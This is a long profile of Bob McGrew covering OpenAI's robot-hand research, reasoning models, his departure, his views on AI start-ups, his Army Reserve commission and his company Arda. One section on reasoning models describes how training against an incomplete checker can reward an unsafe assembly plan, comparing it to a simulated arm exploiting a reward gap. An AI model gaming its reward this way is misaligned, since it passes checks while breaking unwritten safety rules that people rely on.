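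Welinder said in the interview that starting with a simpler problem would have been quicker, because the team could have found out what was going wrong before adding complications. The team began with $100 webcams, but he came to think a $10,000 camera was worth the money if it saved six months of misery.

### Why OpenAI stopped

In a June 2021 podcast interview, Biewald's *Wojciech Zaremba* (2021), Zaremba revealed that OpenAI had closed its robotics team. The news spread in July, when VentureBeat reported it in *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021) quotes a company statement that dates the decision to October 2020. OpenAI said it was making faster progress in reinforcement learning with other approaches, such as training on human feedback.

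Zaremba's explanation was that OpenAI made huge progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that a lack of data was holding robotics back. The 13,000 years of practice all involved one hand and one cube, in a simulation that the team had to build first. Robotics had nothing like the internet's supply of text, which already exists and covers almost every subject.

Zaremba, quoted in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021), said the team had thought it could go very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself. He had come to believe that some components were missing. One was pre-training, in which a model learns general skills from a lot of existing data before it learns a particular task. He thought pre-training improved a model about a hundred times more cheaply, and OpenAI had just seen it work with the language model GPT-3.

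Zaremba still believed in the robotics team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued. But OpenAI's goal was general AI, and robots had become a slow way to pursue it. The team's closure is therefore weak evidence against robot learning as a business, and the hand's success rates are a better basis for judging it.

Some roboticists doubted that the task needed so much learning. In a comment under Oitzman's article, Oliver Brock linked to videos of a robot that he said achieved similar manipulation with no learning or data. Many factories would prefer that approach if it worked for their parts, since engineers can inspect it and don't need months of computing to change it.

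Zaremba had suggested that OpenAI might return to robotics once video models were powerful enough, and the company restarted its robotics work in 2024. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reported that OpenAI was hiring research engineers to train models for its partners' robots. The Robot Report described this as a restart after a three-year break. McGrew left OpenAI that year.

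Domain randomization outlasted the original team. *DexMani* (2026), a paper on rotating objects with a robot hand, still uses it to train policies that run on a real hand without further training. *DexMani* also uses touch, which OpenAI's researchers avoided in 2018 because they could not simulate the sensor readings accurately. It reduces each reading to contact or no contact, which is much easier to simulate.

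### What a factory would have needed

The research addressed a real factory problem. Ordinary robot programs often fail when a fixture is a millimetre out of place, and a policy that can handle cubes of many sizes ought to tolerate such errors better. A hand that can turn a part over in its fingers could also do without some of the holders that robots now use to change their grip.

But it was far too unreliable. With sensors inside the cube, the best policy averaged 26.8 moves per trial, so it failed about once in every 30 moves. To finish the 43-move scramble 99 times out of 100, it would have to fail no more than about once in 4,300 moves.

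The drone line in the earlier example builds 80 drones per shift. If one station needed ten moves per drone and failed once in 30 moves, it would fail on about 23 of the 80 drones. With cameras alone, the hand failed about once in 14 moves. At that rate, it would spoil or delay more than half the drones. Factory parts don't usually have sensors inside them, so the camera figure is more relevant.

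Most assembly is easier than manipulating a loose cube in one hand. A fixture can hold the part still, and a simple gripper may be enough, so a robot fitting a battery could do much better than this. But in a factory too, small chances of failure add up over a long series of moves, and someone has to clear up after each failure.

Changing the product would also have been a problem. Switching from a block to a prism took more training and gave worse results, and moving a battery could mean updating the simulation, training again and running more tests on the real robot. The computing might take only days, but OpenAI's delays came mostly from the hardware. Hardware also causes most of the delays on the robot lines that McGrew now says take three to six months to change.

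His team spent years teaching a robot one skill. By 2025 he thought robotics was a good field for a start-up again, because newer companies could build on language and vision models to teach robots many tasks in months.

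## 2020 to 2024: from GPT-3 to reasoning models, and leaving OpenAI

McGrew spent his last years at OpenAI managing the people who built that generation of language and vision models.

### What he managed

Sources often get McGrew's title wrong. Lonsdale introduced him in August 2023 as OpenAI's vice president of research. He was chief research officer by 25 September 2024, according to *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (O'Brien, 2024), so he was promoted at some point in those 13 months. A podcast host who interviewed him that December said he had been chief research officer for six and a half years, which can't be right. Wallstreetcn's translation of the interview, *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024), gives his title as chief scientist, a job held by Ilya Sutskever and then Jakub Pachocki. Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with him lists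 him as chief technology officer, which was Mira Murati's job.

He did research himself on the robot hand and co-authored the papers on it. He was also one of dozens of co-authors of OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes code, but with language models he was mainly a manager. Lonsdale credits him with helping build the GPT models and launch ChatGPT, and with overseeing DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions.

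McGrew gives the scientific credit to other people. In an interview translated by Wallstreetcn, he said Alec Radford had basically invented the GPT series. Aditya Ramesh spent 18 months to two years on DALL-E, trying to generate a picture of a pink panda ice skating, which he was sure was not in the training data. About a year in, Sutskever showed McGrew a blur, pink at the top and white at the bottom, and said it was starting to work. McGrew couldn't see much in it. Someone still had to decide to keep funding the project, and such decisions were a large part of running the research.

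OpenAI gave its engineers and researchers the same title, "member of the technical staff". McGrew told Sequoia Capital that the practice predated him and was probably the idea of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. At Google Brain, where many of OpenAI's founders had worked, people with doctorates did research while software engineers handled the data and wrote the code. McGrew thought this division made the research worse, because researchers who don't write code can't understand how their systems behave. He cited Radford as a good example, since he wrote his own data-collection programs. The single title also helped people without doctorates, including Radford and Ramesh.

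It didn't stop the fights over credit. The first and last names on an academic paper matter most, so a researcher who shares a project can lose recognition. McGrew sometimes had to ask people to give up a project they loved, or to share a breakthrough they could have reached alone, because two or three of them would get there sooner. OpenAI tried listing itself as the first author on some papers, and that worked for a time. Otherwise he had no general solution. For each project, he worked out what each person wanted and tried to arrange the research so that they all got it.

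Palantir had similar arguments, with field engineers and product engineers each convinced that they did most of the work. But McGrew says engineers assume that they are all building one product, whereas researchers arrive from academia without that assumption. McGrew was the boss, and the people who gave up their projects might describe the arguments differently.

### The plan in 2020

McGrew says that OpenAI's leaders could foresee most of the next five years as soon as they had trained GPT-3. He remembers sitting in a room with Sutskever, Radford and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival lab Anthropic, and finding the roadmap fairly obvious.

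The OpenAI team would put far more computing power into pre-training on text, add images and sound, and eventually get a model to operate a computer. McGrew says the project to teach GPT-3 to code began in January 2020, as soon as the team had seen the model. The first experiments with letting a model compute longer before answering also began around 2020. Serious work on reasoning started in 2021, after Anthropic's founders had left.

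Bigger pre-training was the expensive part. According to Wallstreetcn's translation, each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Even an impressive new algorithm might only double or triple efficiency, so most of the increase has to wait for new data centres. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of its computing power. Returns therefore diminish, and if one step up takes 100 times the computing power, two steps take 10,000 times.

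Other parts of the plan took years. Of the two people who worked on the early computer-use project, one went to Anthropic and the other stayed at OpenAI and developed Operator, its agent for using a computer. Both companies had to wait until models were good enough at understanding what was on the screen.

The success of OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2 convinced the company's leaders that they could solve problems by scaling up. They then closed the games and robotics teams to concentrate on language models and other generative models. McGrew, who had joined OpenAI to work on robotics, called the decision critical and very painful.

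He told this story in 2024 and 2025, after the bets had paid off, when it was easy to remember the outcome as obvious from the start. He was less accurate about robots, which he thought in 2015 were about five years from practical use. He now says that was completely wrong.

The plan also didn't include anything like the public response to ChatGPT. McGrew and his colleagues were evidently better at predicting what models would be able to do than how many people would want to use them. By November 2022 OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, and McGrew didn't think ChatGPT was quite good enough to release. John Schulman, the co-founder leading the team, wanted some experience with outside users. McGrew would have considered a thousand users a success. Within days of the release, OpenAI was moving computers from research to keep the service running.

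### How a reasoning model learns

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. McGrew explained the need for one by asking his interviewers to imagine multiplying two five-digit numbers. Most people can do it, but almost all of them need time to work it out, and GPT-3 had to answer more or less instantly.

Take 47,382 × 60,915. One way is to split up the second number:

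- 47,382 × 60,000 = 2,842,920,000
- 47,382 × 900 = 42,643,800
- 47,382 × 15 = 710,730
- Total: 2,886,274,530

None of these steps is hard, but people usually publish their conclusions without the reasoning that led to them. A model trained to imitate human text therefore gets few examples of that reasoning and has to learn on its own which steps lead to correct answers.

It does so by reinforcement learning, the same trial and error that trained the robot hand. OpenAI has not published its full recipe, but a simple version goes like this:

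1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. Let it write several attempts, including the working, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. Score each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Subtract the average score of the group from each attempt's score.
5. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the attempts above zero, and less likely to write what it wrote in those below.

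Four invented attempts at the multiplication might look like this. Their average score is 0.5.

| Working | Answer | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,880,000,000 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Splits the number, forgets a carry | 2,886,273,530 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Splits the number, adds correctly | 2,886,274,530 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Splits the number, forgets a carry, checks and fixes it | 2,886,274,530 | 1 | +0.5 |

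Nobody marks the individual steps, so the second attempt counts against splitting the number, even though splitting was sensible. But splitting also appears in both successful attempts, so it gains 0.5 overall. Checking also gains 0.5, while answering without any working loses 0.5. Over many thousands of problems, the model picks up the habits that tend to produce right answers.

This only works if some attempts succeed. If all four fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, like the robot arm whose puck never reached the target. Pre-training, which the robot hand didn't have, largely solves this problem because the model can already do enough arithmetic to get some answers right.

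Letting a model think for longer is also another way to use more computing power. McGrew compared a model that answers in a few seconds with one that thinks for several hours, which is roughly 10,000 times as much computing if the model can make good use of it. This doesn't require a new data centre, but the extra computing time still costs money. He put the effective computing power of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at 100 times that of GPT-4, by various measures he didn't specify. He considered o1 the next generation despite its modest name.

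OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It reported that the full model solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, its earlier model. On GPQA, a set of science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine, o1 scored about 78% and experts with doctorates about 70%. McGrew remembers GPQA as completely saturated by then, with only dull or badly worded questions left, which seems slightly overstated given o1's score.

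Reasoning models have since surpassed those results. By late 2026, they had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Can it plan an assembly line?

A program can check a model's answer to the drone line example from earlier, because the rules for balancing a line are exact. A company could invent thousands of products and have a model practise balancing lines for them, as it practises multiplication. This might not be necessary, because McGrew says these gains carry over between subjects, as when work on mathematics made models better at legal reasoning.

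Ordinary software can balance an assembly line once someone enters the tasks, times and dependencies. It is harder to work out the dependencies from the drawings, such as noticing that a battery in its new bay now has to go in before the circuit board. Each dependency found can make the current plan unworkable. A reasoning model can trace the effects from station to station, find one that exceeds its allotted time, and go back to revise the plan. Dina reported that Arda's agent works on this kind of problem.

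However, a checker can enforce only the rules that somebody has written down. If nobody has recorded that the battery must stay unplugged during wiring, a plan that plugs it in early can still get full marks, and training might even encourage this if the scoring favours speed. The simulated arm learned not to touch its box because of a similar gap in its reward.

Long plans also leave more room for mistakes. If a model gets each of 200 assembly steps right 99% of the time, independently, it has about a 13% chance of writing the whole document without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 82%. McGrew's rule of thumb in 2024 was that each extra nine of reliability takes about ten times the computing power and a year or two of work. Models are much better now, but the risk of error is still a good reason to have an engineer review the draft, when a wrong step can be fixed in a few minutes, before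 it ruins a batch of drones.

Checking plans gets much harder when the only way to do it is to build something. A program can check 100,000 written plans quickly. If each check takes five minutes of physical assembly, checking that many would take one workbench 347 days of nonstop work, not counting broken parts.

Simulation avoids some of that. But McGrew said in 2024 that simulators handle rigid objects well and soft ones, like cloth and cardboard, badly. A battery lead is also soft. His team had also found that solving the Rubik's cube in simulation was quick compared with the rest of the work.

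AI researchers are trying to make reinforcement learning less dependent on results that are easy to check. In Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Pachocki discussed extending it to longer tasks and to fields where results are harder to verify. That could help a model judge whether an instruction is clear or a layout is sensible, but a factory still has to try inserting the battery to find out whether it sticks.

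### Leaving OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him five days later. The News, citing McGrew's CNBC interview, reported that he stayed through the crisis because he wanted to ship the company's reasoning product. He announced his departure shortly after OpenAI released the preview of o1.

Murati announced on Wednesday 25 September 2024 that she was leaving. Within hours, Altman announced that McGrew was leaving too, along with Barret Zoph, who led post-training, the work that shapes how a model behaves after its initial training. Altman wrote that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably", O'Brien reported. Murati and Zoph later started an AI company together.

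Three senior resignations in one day look coordinated, and Altman had reason to reassure people. OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion in a deal that would reportedly value it at $150 billion, according to *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down* (Brice, 2024). Altman admitted the departures were abrupt. DatacenterDynamics quotes him relaying Murati's reasons for her timing: there is never a good time, advance notice would have leaked, and she wanted to leave while the company was doing well. Those reasons don't explain why the other two left that day. Still, people can decide separately and announce together, and nothing McGrew has said since contradicts Altman.

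OpenAI was losing many of its early leaders. Sutskever had left in May, and Schulman had gone to Anthropic in August. Only three of the 11 founders remained, one of them on sabbatical (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team, had resigned and accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI was also planning to end its non-profit board's control over the business.

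McGrew cited none of this when the podcast host asked why he had left OpenAI. He said he had worked there for eight years, which must include his part-time start in 2016, and had done most of what he came to do. His research programme had been pre-training, multimodal models and reasoning, and he felt OpenAI had now dealt with those problems. He said it was no coincidence that he resigned after OpenAI released the o1 preview. He added that the job was hard and he wanted to hand it to people excited about what remained.

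Maginative reported that Mark Chen took over the research organisation alongside Pachocki. McGrew seems to have stayed on for several weeks, perhaps to help with the handover. According to the podcast description for Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 51* (2024), he was chief research officer until November.

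## After OpenAI: an argument about start-ups and a commission in the Army Reserve

By June 2025 McGrew was working alone. He told Sequoia Capital that he could have hired an assistant, but it was more fun to do things himself and let an AI handle his calendar. He used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report, about five times a week, sometimes to look into an idea for a start-up, such as robotics.

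He also advised Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company that Murati started after leaving OpenAI. He invested in and advised Distyl, which builds AI systems for large businesses, and invested in Outtake, a cybersecurity start-up that OpenAI had used and that was run by former Palantir staff. These ties matter because he was giving his views on where start-ups could make money and used Distyl as an example.

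### The argument

McGrew was talking about agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Once a model can do a job, there is no limit on how many copies of that worker people can run. The skill stops being scarce, so competition pushes the price of an agent down towards the cost of the computing it uses.
2. The leading models are all very good, and a business can easily swap one for another. Using a good model therefore doesn't protect a start-up from competitors.
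3. Much of the data that companies guard is stored labour, such as what somebody learned by calling all the customers. AI can now redo that labour, so the data protects its owner less than it used to.
4. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, see a business problem as a reason to train a model to do something new. Most companies' problems are too small to be worth that.
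5. So start-ups are safest where they have to understand something deeply outside the model, such as how a particular business works.

Many start-ups will struggle to charge much because agents are cheap, models can be swapped and data can be copied. The case that any of them can succeed depends on the claim about frontier labs, which has proved the least accurate.

### How cheap can an agent get?

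McGrew's example was an AI lawyer. Lawyers can charge a lot because few people have the training, and that scarcity ends once a model has it. Founders overlook this when they assume that their agent can charge a lot too.

Suppose a lawyer charges $500 to review a lease, and an agent can do it with $2 of computing. The first company to sell the agent might charge $250. A competitor can build on the same model, charge $125 and still make a large profit, and the next one can charge $60. McGrew expects the price to settle somewhat above the cost of computing, since a company could always use its computers for something else. He thinks people should want this future, because everyone could afford a lawyer. Human lawyers would still give advice that depends on knowing a client's business well.

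The price of using AI models was falling. In the same month, OpenAI cut the price of o3, then its best reasoning model, by 80%, from $40 to $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output. Competitors were also catching up quickly. McGrew pointed out that OpenAI had worked on reasoning models for years, but that they had spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within months.

A cheaper ingredient doesn't always make a product cheaper. A client who can't tell a good lease review from a bad one may pay extra for a name they trust or a firm they can sue. Prices should fall fastest where buyers can easily check the work.

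Computing can also be expensive. McGrew earlier estimated that if a model's quick answer costs one cent, an answer that takes hours of reasoning costs $100. An agent for hard problems could therefore sell at the cost of its computing and still be expensive. Agents, including the "infinite" lawyers, run in data centres, so a shortage of chips would raise the price further.

The argument also implies that the pricing advice he gave start-ups three months later, to charge for solving the customer's problem, works only if nobody else can solve it equally well. Otherwise a competitor can offer the same result for less, and the customer won't need to pay what it is worth. Palantir's high gross margin shows that a company can build on other people's models and still charge far more than its costs, but Palantir had spent two decades embedding itself in its customers' operations.

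### Swapping models

McGrew said that selling models is not a very good business, considering what they cost to train. Most everyday questions go to distilled models, smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, and competition there is fierce. He thinks the labs train big models mainly to get a chance at the valuable products that come next, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. All of the labs also wanted coding as a product.

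This was slightly awkward for an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab to say, which makes it more believable than his praise for companies like Distyl.

McGrew's own habits count against the idea that customers switch easily. He used o3 almost exclusively, and though he had heard that Google's Gemini 2.5 was really good and thought he could probably use it, he asked, "if it's good enough, why switch?" A business has more reason to shop around than one person using a chatbot, because its bills are larger. But it also has more to redo if it switches, since its engineers have written instructions and tests to suit the quirks of one model.

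Small differences between models also matter more in long jobs, like the 200-step assembly document described earlier. Two models might seem about equally good on single questions, but a manufacturer that swapped one for the other to save money would notice the difference fairly soon.

If models turn out to be hard to swap, start-ups are in more trouble than McGrew suggested. A lab with a clearly better model would be both a start-up's supplier and its strongest competitor, and it could raise its prices or keep its best version for its own agent.

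### Which data AI can redo

A few years before the interview, companies in fields like finance were excited about training their own models on data that nobody else had. McGrew said that all of these models turned out worse than the next generation of GPT. He didn't name any, and "all" may be an overstatement, but his reasoning is sensible. He said a smarter model that can take in new information does better than a weaker one that has memorised old information.

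He then extended the point to data that companies had collected through years of work, arguing that a competitor's AI could phone the same customers, run the same survey and work through the same case studies. That is true up to a point, because customers would presumably stop answering if every competitor's AI phoned them.

McGrew allowed for some exceptions. He put the data that the code editor Cursor gets from programmers, and that Tesla gets from its cars, somewhere in the middle, because there is so much of it. But training on users' data is risky, since a model may memorise something about one person and reveal it to another. He thought the most useful private data was the kind that customers trust a company to use on their behalf. His financial adviser, for example, knows his whole portfolio and how much risk he will accept, which lets her choose his next investment but doesn't make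 her a better adviser in general.

Factories have plenty of data of that kind. They also have data that AI can't recreate with more effort, because someone had to wait for the events it records. An agent can estimate from a drawing how long it takes to close a drone's cover, but it can't work out that one supplier's glue fails in humid weather unless somebody has used the glue in those conditions and written down what happened.

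### Would the labs stay away?

McGrew gave two examples of companies that build a system around models instead of training them: Palantir, with its AIP platform for connecting language models to a customer's business, and Distyl.

He says the easy jobs are in regulated industries, where the work already follows set procedures. A healthcare company that deals with insurers, for example, must follow rules closely. An AI can't just read the clinical guidelines and start making decisions, but engineers can turn the guidelines into something it can follow.

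McGrew said that managers often don't know what their staff do all day, and that the staff can give examples but can't describe a single workflow because they don't follow one. Distyl uses AI to interview the staff, combines their answers with the company's data, and turns the result into a process that a model can carry out. An interview like this could capture what the factory worker does when a battery sticks, which is to tilt it and try again.

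McGrew thought labs would leave this work alone because each company's problem is small. But he also said that together these problems are one big opportunity for anyone who builds the system around the model, which would seem to appeal to labs too. OpenAI began building its own team of forward deployed engineers in 2025, and Anthropic has hired for the same role, so labs evidently want some of this business, at least from large customers.

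They haven't taken it from Palantir, which is still growing fast. A lab can send engineers to a limited number of sites, and its engineers have an obvious reason to recommend its own models. The opening that leaves is narrower than the one McGrew described. It consists of smaller customers and fields where the labs would have to learn a lot before they were useful.

AI may also make a business easier to understand, which weakens the protection he was recommending. If Distyl's AI can interview a company's staff, so can a competitor's. By McGrew's own reasoning about data, what they learn is stored labour. The competitor would still need the customer to give it access, so the lasting advantage is probably the customer's trust and the difficulty of replacing a system that works. Similarly, McGrew expected companies in general to keep protecting themselves through brand, economies of scale, and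 network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

He did see one new advantage for start-ups. A start-up might copy an established company's technology and find customers while that company is still reorganising to use AI. Discussing Outtake, which uses agents for security work with very little human input, he said that models could already do most bulk tasks of this kind. If yours can't, he said, "that's your fault". Organisations are slower because they have to change how they work and how many people they employ.

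All of this assumes that models keep improving along familiar lines. McGrew predicted that people looking back from 2035 would see no fundamental ideas beyond transformers (the design behind modern language models), larger pre-training, reasoning, and better handling of images and sound. He said he hoped he was wrong, because that would be more fun. He also thought people outside the frontier labs no longer saw the important new ideas in reasoning, which was a good reason for someone who had just left a lab to use models rather than build competing ones.

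### Robotics again

Robotics interested McGrew most. He thought it was near the end of its research stage and months or a few years from commercial use. The labs had it on their roadmaps, but far enough off that it reminded him of AI a few years earlier.

He named Skild and Physical Intelligence as well-placed companies. Physical Intelligence was teaching robots various jobs, such as folding laundry and packing egg crates, and people could now describe such jobs to a robot in words. He suggested that a new company do something different.

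His 2015 forecast about robots had been badly wrong, and the new one is too vague to test easily. Sixteen months later he told CNBC that robotics was next on Arda's product roadmap, as The News reported, so "months" was too optimistic for his own company, though "years" may still be right.

### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025, McGrew became a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve. Three other technology executives took the oath with him: Shyam Sankar, his old colleague at Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. The Army had created a unit for them, Detachment 201, named after the code a web server sends when it has created something new.

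The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes the members as part-time senior advisers who work on "targeted projects". The U.S. Army Reserve's photo caption from the ceremony, *Army Reserve Soldiers front and center of Army's new Detachment 201* (2025), lists McGrew's expertise as AI, large language models, robotics, data integration, and building research and engineering teams. According to Chapados, McGrew told The Wall Street Journal that he had always believed America was a force for good and needed a strong military to be one.

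Members must serve at least 112 hours a year, only about two hours a week, and can work remotely, Baker (2026) reported in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*. They started at a rank that most officers take more than ten years to reach. The Army often brings in doctors and chaplains above the lowest rank too, but they go through a form of boot camp. The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits* reported that the four executives could skip the fitness test and were due to take a two-week course instead of the usual six-week one.

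In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, explained why the tech executives joined the Army Reserve instead of giving the same advice as civilians. He said that they wanted to serve in uniform, and that units respond differently to someone who wears one.

Early descriptions of the work had little to do with factories. The Week, citing The Wall Street Journal, said the officers would probably teach soldiers to use AI systems, use health data to improve fitness, and advise the Army on buying more commercial technology. In Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025), an Army spokesman emphasised recruiting and training people with technical skills.

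A year later, the officers' reported work was much closer to manufacturing. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the first four officers had influenced the analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the Organic Industrial Base, and strategies for autonomous systems and defence against drones.

The Army calls its government-owned factories and depots the Organic Industrial Base. Wheaton (2025), in *People and progress*, counts 17 arsenals, depots and ammunition plants under one command alone. The Army spent more than $1 billion modernising such sites in fiscal 2025, according to its *Army delivers OIB Transformation update on Capitol Hill*. The money paid for robotic welding on the Abrams tank production line in Alabama and work on a bomb production line in Oklahoma. At an arsenal in Illinois, the Army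 made a custom fixture for a new vehicle line, the kind of part that delays many commercial robot projects.

The four officers can't have had much influence on most of that spending, because the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2025, less than four months after they took the oath. They could have influenced later investments, but the Army hasn't said which ones or how.

Miller gave DefenseScoop a little more detail. He said the group had helped to find the critical munitions supply chains where the Army could shorten manufacturing cycles, to adapt self-driving technology from cars to robots in the air and at sea, and to send software developers to work with operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division. Palantir had worked in a similar way, putting developers next to the customers who used its software, so this would have been a natural job for Sankar or McGrew. When DefenseScoop asked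 for more about the unit's work, an Army spokesperson repeated the published list.

The Army commissioned three more executives under this arrangement in June 2026, and it has cut the time needed to bring in such officers from more than 18 months to about six months. In November, Harper (2026) reported in *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* that the Navy wants to recruit technology experts into its own Reserve in a similar way.

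### The conflict of interest

The new officers could keep their civilian careers, and on 1 July 2025 a campaign group that objected to this, the Democracy Defenders Fund, asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate all four appointments. Its letter, quoted by MeriTalk, compared them to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox". The group feared that the officers might favour their outside employers or use non-public government information. It cited a federal law that bars government employees from working on matters where they or an outside employer could realistically gain or lose money.

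Shannon French, an ethicist, told USA Today that the appointments were driven more by hype from AI companies than by the military's needs, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield*.

The complaint was strongest against Sankar. According to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*, Palantir won an $823 million Army contract, and Sankar reportedly holds stock and options worth more than $200 million. The complaint was weaker against McGrew because he had left OpenAI months earlier, and the only current job the Army listed for him was adviser to Thinking Machines Lab.

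In the Army's first response, a spokesman told Breaking Defense that the officers' work would not revolve around big purchases or programs of record, which are established programmes with their own place in the budget. He said firewalls would protect both the Army and the companies.

By June 2026 the Army had a more detailed answer. Another spokesperson, Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, told DefenseScoop that officers must recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests. They fill in a confidential financial disclosure form and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task before the officers work on it. The law also bars them from choosing vendors. Miller said that Sankar, for example, can't deal with any AI program as a reservist but has helped the Army manage talent.

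The executives can go on selling to the Pentagon in their civilian jobs, but have to stay away from Army work related to those sales when they serve as officers. This is consistent with reports from 2025 that they would not have to recuse themselves from all business with the Defense Department.

Even if everyone follows the rules, outsiders can't confirm it, because the disclosure forms are confidential and the Army doesn't publish its legal reviews or a list of who worked on what. Officers can also learn things that would be useful to their companies. Suppose an officer discovers that a shell factory is running late because of one slow inspection station. He can recuse himself from any contract to fix it, but when he goes back to his company he still knows that the Army has a problem his software might solve. He isn't allowed to use that knowledge, though it would be hard to prove that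 he had.

The Next Web's account of the dispute, written a year later, mentions the request for an investigation but doesn't mention an investigation taking place. It argues that the Army, rather than its critics, now has to prove that the separation works.

### McGrew's own case

McGrew's position changed when he co-founded Arda later in 2025. Its first customer, Anduril, sells to the Army. Fortune (2025) reported that Anduril had taken over a project worth up to $22 billion to supply the Army with about 120,000 augmented-reality headsets. Anduril also makes drones and counter-drone systems. If the Army buys more from Anduril, Anduril has more to build, and Arda sells production-planning software. The Army's own factories could also be Arda customers.

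On a strict reading of the recusal rule, McGrew should stay out of much of what the first group worked on. Advice on drones or counter-drone systems could affect Anduril, and advice on investment in factories could affect Arda directly. Advice on munitions supply chains would probably pose a conflict too. He could still help with recruiting engineers or sending developers to work with units. The Army would want advice on its factories from a founder of a factory-software company, but this reading would rule that out.

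No public source, including the Army's announcements and Miller's interview, shows which projects McGrew worked on. The Army credits the group as a whole. No source shows that he broke a rule, or whether he declared Arda on his disclosure form. In June 2026 the public could not have known about the conflict, because Arda was still secret.

He was probably still serving then. The Army's announcement that month listed him among the first four officers and didn't suggest that any had left, and The Next Web counted seven members, which includes all four. The Army had updated Weil's entry to show that he no longer worked at OpenAI, so it hadn't simply copied the old list. But it still described McGrew as a current adviser to Thinking Machines Lab and didn't mention Arda. It is not publicly known whether he has stayed in the Reserve since Arda's launch in October 2026.

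## 2025 to late 2026: Arda's founding, funding and first product

McGrew started Arda with three other people in 2025 and spent about a year building software with Anduril before the public launch. The Wall Street Journal reported on 4 March 2026 that Arda was raising money, so outsiders could have heard of the company three months before the Army's June announcement. But summaries of that article don't mention Anduril, and Arda's link to Anduril matters most for the conflict of interest.

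### The founders

Two of the co-founders, Alex Mark and Jacob Frick, were engineers at Palantir. The third, Augustus Odena, worked at Google and Meta and helped create Adept, a start-up that built AI agents to operate ordinary business software, according to UA.News' *Arda startup raises $230 million at a $1.5 billion valuation*.

Between them, the founders have experience with agents and with large customers' messy data, which covers much of what Arda's first product needs. They seem to have less experience with factories. Nexithon Technologies reported that Arda has hired AI researchers from MIT and manufacturing engineers from Tesla, and the engineers should help with this. In the terms McGrew used for Palantir's site teams, the founders are mostly Deltas, who write the software, and the people from Tesla are Echoes, who know the customer's trade.

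Arda, like Palantir and Anduril, takes its name from J.R.R. Tolkien. Arda is Tolkien's word for the world, and according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing*, a summary of the Journal's article, the name refers to connecting AI with the physical world.

### The money

Arda has announced two rounds of funding. Reports of "$230 million" round the total down slightly.

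| Round | Amount | Led by | Also took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $72 million | Accel, Founders Fund | Khosla Ventures, XYZ Venture Capital |
| Series A, October 2026 | $160 million | Altimeter, Accel, Khosla Ventures | XYZ Venture Capital, 8VC, SV Angel, Felicis |
| Total | $232 million | | |

The Series A valued the company at $1.5 billion. In March, the Journal had reported a $70 million raise at a $700 million valuation. It is unclear whether that was the seed round.

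The $70 million round reported in March was very probably the $72 million seed. StrictlyVC's *Anthropic tries to get back in with the DoD*, a newsletter that covered the March report, listed Founders Fund and Accel as the expected leaders, with Khosla and XYZ contributing. The same four firms had the same roles in the seed. MEXC's *Sources say a former OpenAI executive is raising $70 million* (2026), a reposted brief that gets McGrew's surname wrong, said the deal was still open and its terms could change, which could easily explain the extra $2 million. Arda's funding total also leaves no room for a third round, since a separate $70 million would have brought it to $302 million. But neither Arda's launch figures nor the March reports identify the two as the same round, so the seed's $700 million valuation is likely but unconfirmed.

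If it was, the company's price roughly doubled in seven months. Apoorv Agrawal of Altimeter, who led the later round, told CNBC that the price was "steep today" but that manufacturing is a $3 trillion industry in the United States alone, Nexithon reported. An industry's size is a poor guide to how much of it one software company can capture. Arda would need to explain how much manufacturers spend on planning assembly lines, which is far less.

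Some of these investors also have ties to the customer. Founders Fund is a major backer of Anduril, and 8VC is the firm of Joe Lonsdale, McGrew's old friend from Palantir. Anduril's use of the software is still real, but these ties make it an easier first customer to win than a manufacturer without them would be. Investors who know both companies well may also have needed less persuading.

### Did the plan change?

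The product described in March sounds quite different from the one Arda launched. People familiar with the company told the Journal that Arda was developing a platform with a video model that would analyse factory-floor footage and use it to train robots to run factories autonomously. In October, Arda launched an agent that helps engineers plan lines where people do the assembly.

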